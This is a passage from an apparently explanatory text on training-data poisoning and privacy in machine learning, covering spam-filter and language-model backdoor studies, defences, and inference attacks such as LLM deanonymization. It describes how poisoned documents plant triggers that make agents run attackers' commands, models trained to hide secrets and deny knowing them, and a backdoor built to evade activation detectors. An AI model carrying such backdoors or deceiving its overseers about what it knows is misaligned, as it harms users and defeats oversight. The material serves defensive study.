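A public "report spam" button also lets attackers influence the training data. Accidental errors tend to be scattered. If users mislabel a random 1% of mail, a word that occurs in 22 training messages has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing in any mislabeled message. But an attacker can put the same word in every message he plants, make each message look ordinary, and choose the messages that do most to change the classification he is targeting.

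Accidental errors can also be concentrated, as with the accountant's invoices, so a cluster of wrong labels doesn't prove that anyone attacked the filter. But an attacker can adapt, so a defence has to keep working after the attacker learns about it.

### What poisoning does to a model

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on a wide range of inputs. In a spam filter that assigns weights to words, it shifts the weights of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter starts marking genuine mail of every kind as spam and users soon complain.

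Targeted poisoning changes how a model classifies particular inputs, for instance by raising the weights on the names of one company and its products. Test accuracy barely changes because few test messages contain those words.

A backdoor changes the scores of messages that contain the trigger, such as an unusual phrase in a signature, and leaves other scores roughly as they were. A test on ordinary mail, however large, will not reveal the change. In a neural network, the change may also be spread over many parameters, so an engineer cannot find it by reading the weights.

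### How the SpamBayes attack worked

SpamBayes, the filter attacked in 2008, scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give a formula equivalent to

$$P(w)=\frac{S_w/S}{S_w/S+H_w/H}$$

Here $S$ and $H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $S_w$ and $H_w$ are the numbers that contain the word $w$. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and "barometer" occurs in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which makes a message containing it more likely to be classified as legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. All 101 messages are correctly labelled as spam, so checking the labels would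 not expose the attack.

The experiment used a public collection of 92,189 emails, with 10,000 messages in the training set. Training on 101 attack messages (about 1%) containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An attack using an English dictionary did less damage because dictionaries lack the slang and misspellings found in real mail. Counting messages understates the size of the attack. At 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a limit on message length would have weakened the attack considerably.

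The targeted version needs shorter messages but more knowledge of the target email. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, staff and products. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen emails. When they used 300 attack messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

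### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a language model's training text to poison it, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

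Models of every size tested learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training text, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, they also needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

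The SpamBayes formulas suggest why clean data might dilute a backdoor so little. The filter does not use $P(w)$ directly. It blends it with a starting guess $x$, to which it gives the weight of $s$ messages:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N_w\,P(w)}{s+N_w}$$

$N_w$ is the number of training messages that contain the word. If $s=1$, $x=0.5$, and a trigger word occurs only in ten planted messages labeled "not spam", then $P(w)=0$ and $f(w)=0.5/11$, or about 0.05, however large the rest of the training set is. An ordinary word's score does depend on the size of the clean training set. If that set were ten times larger, the same 101 dictionary messages would raise the score of "barometer" only to 0.38, because the clean messages that contain the word would outweigh them.

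A language model's clean training text also contains little that contradicts a rule about a phrase the text never uses, although the model does not count words in this way. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. In one of their tests, however, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with different poison rates and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity followed an approximate power law in the poison rate. An attacker with 250 documents could plant a trigger in a large model but would therefore be unlikely to make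 the whole model noticeably worse.

The number 250 is not a general threshold for dangerous behaviour, because producing gibberish is simple and of little use to an attacker beyond disruption. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### From a web page to a working agent

Two studies from 2026 filled in parts of the path from a planted document to a finished product. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how many comments planted on public web pages would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the planting so as not to harm real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of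 the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. The overall rate is

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which automated posting tools make feasible. Poisoned text in online advertisements would not reach the training set, because it does not appear in the extracted pages.

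Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The table shows the share of test requests on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

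| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one favours the attacker, although a widely used agent would give him many attempts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. The attack also needed about 500,000 documents, which is 0.1% of this training set. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The gibberish experiment got a much stronger result with a tenth as many documents, so the number required probably depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants.

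The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor better through clean training. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data that made models favour one of two rival companies, and larger models lost more of this effect. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the larger ones less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary instruction data affects how a model compares two companies but never activates a hidden rule about a trigger. The reason remains uncertain because the models also differed in size and training.

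Real attempts at poisoning are easier to document than their effects. Besides the attacks on Gmail's filter, a memo from an Israeli security institute (INSS, 2026) lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect text designed to sabotage the companies' models. Outsiders can see what such a campaign publishes but seldom know what a company's filters remove.

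### Controlling where data comes from

Provenance control means recording where each training example came from and who could have changed it, then limiting what less trusted sources can contribute. An email provider can give more weight to spam reports from long-standing accounts that have been accurate, and limit the number of reports it uses from any one account. It can also wait a few weeks before training on new reports, so that people whose genuine mail was reported have time to object.

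These measures make poisoning harder but do not prevent it. If a filter catches 99% of planted documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, he can plant 25,000. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it, and prose contains much less for a filter to detect. Reputable sources can also contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a training set takes from Wikipedia.

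Provenance matters for downloaded models as well as for data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A provider that builds its spam filter on a downloaded language model inherits any backdoor in that model, even if it has checked every email in its own training set.

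### Removing suspicious examples

Before training on a new message, the provider can test whether it would harm the filter. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compared their mistakes on 50 others. They repeated this five times for each message. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught all the attack messages in the test and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

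The same defence failed against the targeted attack. A message aimed at next month's bid does little harm to the classification of the 50 emails in the check, because the bid is not among them. To catch the message, the provider would have to know which future email the attacker was targeting.

Outlier removal discards training examples that look unusual for their class, such as messages whose activations lie far from those of other legitimate mail. It doesn't need a guess about the harm, but as Duddu and colleagues explain, it assumes that poisoned examples resemble outliers. A single message from a dealer in antique barometers is also an outlier, and discarding it removes the filter's only evidence about such mail. Feldman's argument implies that ignoring many such examples would lower accuracy considerably on long-tailed data.

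A coordinated attacker can avoid looking unusual. If he plants 300 similar messages, each has 299 close neighbours with the same label, while the barometer dealer's message has none. Ranking messages by self-influence has the same weakness here as it did with the accountant's invoices.

Limiting the influence of extreme examples is gentler than deleting them, but it still involves a trade-off, which Halder and colleagues calculate. Let $\tau$ be the cap on any example's influence and $\varepsilon$ the share of poisoned examples. Raising the cap preserves more of the signal in rare honest examples, so the error from lost signal shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means that more of the signal lies in extreme examples. But a higher cap also lets each poisoned example pull harder, and that error grows like $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two balance when

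$$\tau^{-\beta}=\varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The remaining error in the estimate is then of order $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of that error, so the damage is of order $\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the exponent is 4/3, and cutting the share of poison tenfold reduces the damage about 22-fold. The damage would typically fall 100-fold in a smooth problem without such extreme examples, so removing poison helps less when rare honest examples matter.

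### A certificate from a vote

None of these defences has a guarantee, but Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain one in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training data. The provider assigns each message to one of $k$ groups by a fixed calculation on its content. It then trains a separate filter on each group, and the filters vote on every new email.

A planted message enters only one group, so it can change only one filter and therefore only one vote. Suppose $n_1$ filters vote for the winning label and $n_2$ for the other. In the worst case, each of $r$ planted messages moves one vote from the winner to the loser, which leaves $n_1-r$ votes against $n_2+r$. The verdict stands as long as

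$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

With 1,001 filters and a vote of 700 to 301, the limit is 199.5, so no set of 199 planted messages could have changed the verdict. This guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, because the argument does not depend on what the messages contain. Each certificate applies to a single email, and is weak if the vote was close. It does not show whether the verdict was correct.

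The drawback is that each filter trains on little data, about 1,000 messages when a million are split into 1,001 groups. The barometer dealer's message reaches only one filter, so it can change at most one of the 1,001 votes. Like outlier removal, the certificate sacrifices rare honest examples because it limits the effect of any few messages, whether honest or malicious.

The certificate also covers a fixed number of planted messages, however large the training set is. An attacker who controls 1% of a million messages has 10,000, enough to reach every group. The provider can make the attack harder by assigning all reports from one account to the same group, so that the certificate covers a fixed number of accounts instead of messages. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images for handwritten digits, but only nine for the small photographs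 in CIFAR-10. Training hundreds of large language models on separate data would be far too expensive for most developers.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

Once spam with the odd signature phrase starts getting through, the provider has its first example of the attack succeeding. It can use influence functions to look for the training messages responsible, but these methods tend to understate the combined effect of a group of messages, and the understatement is extreme in a coordinated attack.

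Suppose the trigger word occurs only in 300 planted messages labelled "not spam". With the same settings, the SpamBayes formula gives the word a score of $0.5/301$, or about 0.0017. Deleting one planted message raises the score by less than 0.00001. Multiplying that change by 300 gives an estimated increase of about 0.0017 for deleting the whole group. Deleting the group would actually raise the score to 0.5, the starting guess, so the estimated increase is 300 times too small.

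A ranking could still help, because deleting any other message would not affect this word at all. The planted messages would tie for first place, but their scores would be tiny. In a neural network, random variation between training runs could easily hide such small differences, so the investigator needs to find the planted messages and test them as a group.

To trace an attack back to poisoned training data, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, group training examples by their effect on the model's parameters. They then approximately remove a group's effect from the model and check whether the attack still works. If it does, they treat the group as clean and divide the remaining examples into smaller groups. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of all the poisoned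 examples.

Redundancy can mislead any search of this kind. If an attacker plants two sets of messages and either is enough to create the backdoor, removing one will leave the attack working and make that set look innocent. After cleaning the data, the provider should retrain, test the trigger again, and resume the search if the spam still gets through. The provider also has to notice the attack before it can start searching, which may take months if the attacker uses the trigger sparingly.

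### When someone manipulates the explanation

*Influence-based Attributions Can Be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that a dishonest model trainer can deliberately distort influence scores. For example, if a company pays its data suppliers according to their influence on the model, the trainer may want to raise a friend's scores. The trainer can do this by choosing slightly different parameters, because many settings give almost the same accuracy but differ in the gradients and curvature used in the influence formula. The researchers changed the scores of chosen examples in this way while keeping accuracy similar.

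An outside spammer cannot choose the parameters, so this attack matters most when the party under investigation also trained the model. An auditor could reduce the risk by retraining the model on the recorded data instead of accepting the finished parameters. Severi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can also help an attacker choose which features to use when poisoning malware data.

### Comparing new messages with trusted ones

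A newer use of influence functions avoids searching the poisoned data altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare each new input with a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each input rises and falls. For a new input $x$, to which the model gives the label $\hat y$, the basic score is the average correlation with the $m$ trusted examples $z_j$:

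$$D(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{Corr}_{\theta}\big[L(z_j,\theta),\,L((x,\hat y),\theta)\big]$$

Suppose a filter recognises genuine invoices mainly through one parameter and the spammer's signature phrase through another. Changing the first parameter affects the loss on a new genuine invoice and on the trusted invoices together, so the correlation is high. The loss on the spammer's message depends on the second parameter, which hardly affects the trusted invoices, so its correlation is close to zero. The correlation therefore distinguishes the two messages, even though the filter may classify them the same way. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should tend to rely on parameters like the second, although real networks rarely separate the two kinds so neatly.

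On a standard benchmark of backdoored image models, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that checks inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one can get 1. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the fall may reflect weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less to prevent. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave the best rating in each case, which a provider could not do without knowing which inputs are malicious.

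The method did especially well on a language model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine activations, separating triggered and ordinary inputs perfectly. The best of four activation-based detectors ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than an ordinary one 91% of the time. Hiding a backdoor this way requires control of the training process, so it is a greater concern with a downloaded model than with poisoned spam reports. The perfect result also doesn't show how well the method would work against a backdoor designed to evade it.

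The calculation takes many runs of the model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm warnings from a faster detector. A provider could apply it to the messages that its probes mark as doubtful, then use any confirmed attack to start tracing the poison. The trusted set would need to contain legitimate mail that an attacker is unlikely to have written, such as messages between the provider's own staff, which may also be private.

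## How does hiding sensitive information differ from not inferring it?

An email provider can restrict who reads its staff's messages, encrypt its users' mail and delete old records. These measures hide information, but they don't stop anyone from inferring it.

Suppose a medical study finds that 60% of people with habit A have condition B, compared with 10% of the whole population. An insurer that knows nothing about Ann puts her chance of having B at 10%. When it learns that she has habit A, it raises the estimate to 60%.

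Whether Ann took part in the study hardly changes what the insurer can infer about her. Suppose 600 of the study's 1,000 participants with the habit had the condition, and Ann was one of the 600. Deleting her record would lower the estimate only from 60% to 59.96% (599 of 999). If she was never in the study, she has no record to delete, and the estimate is still 60%. To prevent the inference, somebody would have to keep the insurer from learning about her habit, suppress the finding, or forbid the insurer to combine the two.

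### Why no useful release can rule out inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Meeting this goal would have protected Ann, but Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful releases of data cannot meet it in general.

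Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but combined with the database it gives her exact height, even if the database doesn't include her.

The proof turns this into a general recipe. Let $w$ be the answers that an analyst can learn from the release and could not have guessed, and let $y$ be a secret about someone, written as a string of bits. A person who knows the database uses $w$ to compute a string $r$, as long as $y$, that looks random to anyone who doesn't know $w$. That person then gives the analyst instructions for computing $r$, along with the hint

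$$z=y\oplus r$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. If the secret is 101 and $r$ is 011, the hint is 110. Without the release, the hint looks random. With it, the analyst computes $r$ and recovers the secret, since 110 ⊕ 011 = 101. Adding noise to the release doesn't help if the answers stay roughly right, because the instructions can include error correction. Releasing nothing would protect the secret, but then nobody learns anything, so Dwork and Naor identify the usefulness of the release as the obstacle.

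They concede that this adversary is arguably contrived, since someone who already knows the secret has to prepare the hint. Ann's insurer needs no such hint because it only has to learn about her habit.

Despite this result, encryption does achieve a guarantee much like the one Dalenius wanted, because the intended reader has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. With a statistical database, however, the user whom the release should inform may also be the adversary.

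Differential privacy gives a more modest guarantee, which limits only the effect of taking part. Suppose that, if Ann stays out of the study, there is a 50% chance that the published results lead an insurer to refuse her. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and no extra allowance ($\delta=0$), joining raises this to at most $50\%\times e^{0.1}$, or about 55%. The guarantee does not limit the 50% itself, which might have been 5% if nobody had done the study.

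The guarantee is also weaker for groups. For $c$ people together, the factor is $e^{\varepsilon c}$, which is about 22,000 for 100 people at the same $\varepsilon$. This is unavoidable, because a method that hid the combined effect of hundreds of people would also hide the link between the habit and the condition.

### Leakage or ordinary statistics?

A trained model can play the same role as the medical study. In an attribute inference attack, someone who knows part of a person's record uses a model to guess a missing sensitive value. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked how much of these attacks' success comes from the model. They compared the attacks with imputation, a long-established way to predict a missing value from the known ones without access to the model.

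Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network on 50,000 of 925,128 hospital records from Texas to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. They then tried to pick out Hispanic patients, about 28% of the total, from 10,000 of the training records without seeing the ethnicity column. The table shows the share of each method's 100 most confident guesses that were right. The columns show how many complete records from the same population the attacker had. Both attacks also used imputation.

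| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| With the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| With the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, but with 50 records, access to the model's internals doubled the success rate. The attack on the internals works much like a probe, using the ten neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the sensitive value.

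Earlier attacks looked more effective because nobody had compared them with imputation. Jayaraman and Evans tested four attacks that use only a model's outputs, and in three of four settings, three of the attacks did no better than always guessing the most common value.

Jayaraman and Evans tested whether the model's internals revealed particular patients' records or only general patterns. They focused on the Hispanic patients whom the attack had identified but imputation had rated unlikely to be Hispanic, 38.6 on average, and retrained the model without their records. The attack still identified 23.4 of them, and it exposed another 10.8 patients who had been safe before. If the model had mainly been leaking individual records, deleting them should have protected nearly everyone.

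Differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ did not help either. The attack's success on the hospital data changed by no more than the experimental noise, while the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%. This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one patient's record, because the attack relied on patterns across many patients.

Most attribute inference therefore seems to be statistical prediction of the kind that affects Ann. Releasing the model can still do harm. An attacker with 50 records and the model's internals did about as well as one with no model and between 500 and 5,000 records. If such records are hard to get, the hospital has given the attacker a useful substitute for them.

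### Is the information gone or only withheld?

Hiding is still necessary because much sensitive information is hard to predict from anything else. For example, studying the population would not reveal a user's password. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes direct leakage, where someone reads the data, from indirect leakage, where someone reconstructs it from a model. Encryption and access controls can prevent direct leakage but not indirect leakage, so a provider that lets outsiders use its model must also hide what the model learned.

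The easiest way to hide sensitive information is to control the model's answers. An output filter might block any reply that contains a customer's phone number, and developers can train the model to refuse questions about customers. But a filter that looks for digits will miss a number spelled out in words, and a model trained to refuse may still store the number in its parameters.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested how well a model can keep a secret. The researchers trained language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the gender when asked. Its training examples never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the kind of advice in them. Another model followed instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding,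 without revealing them. A third gave hints about a secret word but never wrote the word.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The most effective technique was prefilling, or writing the start of the secret-keeping model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting that model continue. With prefilling, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the encoded instructions, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. It did worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

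A model's internals can also reveal a fact that its output withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens showed the probability of the secret word "smile" peaking around layers 30 to 37 of a model that never wrote the word. Cywiński and colleagues found such tools less effective than prefilling when they asked for a secret directly, because a model can refuse a question without activating the secret.

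The models learned all these secrets in a single short round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned during longer training could be harder to extract. But the experiments show that a model's denial is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

Removing information before training is more reliable than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of language models' training data. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than it took to undo safeguards added after training. The models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

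The main difficulty in removing personal data is finding all of it. Hospital reports contain names, dates and places in free text, and a single missed detail can identify a patient. After tests with 15 automatic detectors, Maier (2026) reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that replacing such details has become very safe with a large enough ensemble of detectors. This is encouraging for hospitals that want to share reports, but it does not prevent inferences like the one about Ann, which depend on what the remaining text implies.

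If the information is already in a trained model, developers can try unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen the chosen data. The exact method is to retrain without that data. The voting filters from the defence against poisoning would make this much faster, because the provider would have to retrain only the one filter that had used the deleted message. But retraining removes only what depended on the deleted records. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained without the records of their 38.6 exposed patients, most of those patients remained exposed.

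Retraining a large language model for every request would be too expensive, so developers use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to do badly on the unwanted material and as well as before on everything else. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether this removes facts or only suppresses them. They retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on others. The facts were independent, so learning some should not have taught a model the rest. Yet the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, which shows that unlearning had left most of the information in place.

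### Removing a trait from the data or the activations

To stop its filter from inferring that a user is pregnant, the provider has to address data that correlates with pregnancy as well as the record of pregnancy itself. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 users are pregnant, and 80 of them receive mail from maternity shops, as do 20 of the other 900. If the provider deletes the column that records pregnancy, a user who gets such mail still has an 80% chance of being pregnant, compared with about 2% for a user who does not, and a model can learn to treat the two groups differently.

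The maternity mail is a proxy, permitted information that stands in for the forbidden kind. Deleting it too may still leave other proxies, such as vitamin orders and hospital appointments. In the Texas data, Jayaraman and Evans had dropped race because it was closely correlated with ethnicity, but imputation could still identify Hispanic patients from the remaining columns. Dropping an attribute guarantees only that the model does not use it directly.

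Adversarial censoring goes after the proxies too. An encoder $f$ turns each user's data $x$ into a list of numbers, and the filter $g$ uses the list to predict the label $y$. Meanwhile, an adversary $a$ tries to predict the sensitive trait $s$ from the same list:

$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{a}\;\big[L(g(f(x)),y)-\lambda L(a(f(x)),s)\big]$$

The adversary learns to lower its own loss, and the encoder learns to raise the adversary's loss while keeping the filter accurate. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the provider will give up.

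Encodings can still reveal a trait even when the adversary used in training predicts it no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a new classifier on the finished encodings of tweets, and it predicted the tweeters' demographic traits substantially better than chance. The encoder had learned to hide the traits from the adversary it trained against, which doesn't guarantee that they are hidden from another one.

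Linear concept erasure offers a real but narrower guarantee. The best-known version is LEACE, from a 2023 paper of that name by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues. Let $d$ be the average activation for pregnant users minus the average for other users. Let $\mu$ be the overall average, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. For a trait with two values, LEACE replaces each activation $h$ with

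$$r(h)=h-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d$$

If 10% of users are pregnant, the pregnant users' average activation is $\mu+0.9d$ and the other users' average is $\mu-0.1d$. The fraction is 0.9 at the first average and −0.1 at the second, so subtracting the fraction times $d$ moves both averages to $\mu$. Other formulas would also make the averages equal, but this one changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

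Once both groups have the same average representation, no linear probe can predict the trait better than a constant guess. Any linear probe's score then has the same average in both groups, and with the standard loss for such probes, scores that vary around an average do no better than the average itself. Deleting a single probe's direction would not guarantee this, because a new probe may find the trait in another direction. Amnesic probing therefore repeats the deletion with new linear probes until none can predict the trait, whereas LEACE takes only one step.

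A nonlinear classifier can still recover the sensitive information. Suppose one activation is equally likely to be 2 or −2 for pregnant users, and equally likely to be 1 or −1 for everyone else. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a neural network can do something equivalent.

To prevent every possible classifier from inferring pregnancy, the encoding would have to be statistically independent of it. The filter could then no longer adapt to what pregnant users tend to want, and might send their maternity mail to junk. Formal definitions of attribute privacy exist for database queries, but Duddu and colleagues describe adapting them to machine learning as an open problem.

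### What language models infer from ordinary writing

The provider can alter its own filter's activations, but it cannot control what other models infer from text that its users have published. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the first broad measurement of models' ability to make such inferences in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer eight traits, including age, income, location and sex. The best accuracy was about 85% for the first guess and 95% for the top three guesses.

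In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. A tool that removes names and addresses would leave the phrase in place. The models tested could still infer many traits from text that had been through a commercial anonymiser.

The researchers in this study determined the correct answers by reading the profiles, so the 85% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also search the web for the harder cases. The models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost. This is arguably the more important finding, because the expense of human investigators had protected most people.

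A few traits can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, and 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

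The same team also built a system for matching accounts in bulk. It summarises each account, finds the 100 most similar candidates, and has a language model choose one or abstain. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older method based on listed attributes found 0.1%.

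Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts are not trying to hide, so these rates probably overstate the danger to careful users. They also tried the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists who had expected some anonymity. They judged that it correctly identified 9 of 33, although they could not fully verify the matches.

By late 2026, models no longer needed a web search or a long history of posts to identify a text's author. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without a list of candidates. One test set contained 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorized who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer, out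 of 3,342, for 55% of the reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22%.

Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those from users with more than 500 posts in the past year. On public texts, its answers were right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%, so an attacker could discard the less confident answers and mostly trust the rest.

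A text's subject partly reveals who wrote it. For 34 recent papers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few keywords and asked it to name two people who work on the topic. It named an author of 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it.

Fable 5.2's accuracy depended most on how familiar it was with the user. It was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the Reddit users it had rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it had rated completely unfamiliar. It had apparently learned how certain people write, and what they write about, from their other published text.

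This kind of inference lies between a leaked record and the estimate about Ann. The reviews were never in the training data, so excluding them could not have protected the reviewers. Unlike Ann, the reviewers had contributed to the inference through their own public writing, and someone who had published nothing would have been much safer.

Differential privacy for single posts would not help much either. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ per post, the bound for a user with 500 posts is a factor of $e^{50}$, which is no protection. A useful guarantee would have to treat everything one person wrote as a single record. It is too late to do this for existing models, and Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts does not remove them from a model's parameters. They also found that the models rarely refused to name an author, and that rewriting a text with AI helped only partly, because the content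 still gave clues.

### Does an inference from public facts violate privacy?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in his 2016 essay *Statistical Inference Considered Harmful* that inferring something about a person from other people's data does not violate that person's privacy. Suppose an insurer uses a study linking a habit to illness to draw a conclusion about Ann, who has the habit. If the insurer would reach the same conclusion without Ann's data in the study, then nobody has disclosed anything that she alone could have kept secret. McSherry considers learning how habits relate to illness to be science. If Ann had a right to prevent the inference, she could block a study made up entirely of other people's data, and so could everyone else with the habit. Strobel and Shokri similarly want models to reveal patterns that hold across the population, and count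 only what models reveal beyond those patterns as a privacy violation.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, focus on how inferences affect people. An insurer that refuses Ann because of a 60% estimate harms her as much as one that stole her medical file. The estimate may also be wrong, as it is for 40% of the people with her habit. European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data they supply, but much less over what companies conclude from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion, the conclusion is relevant to the decision, and the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result.

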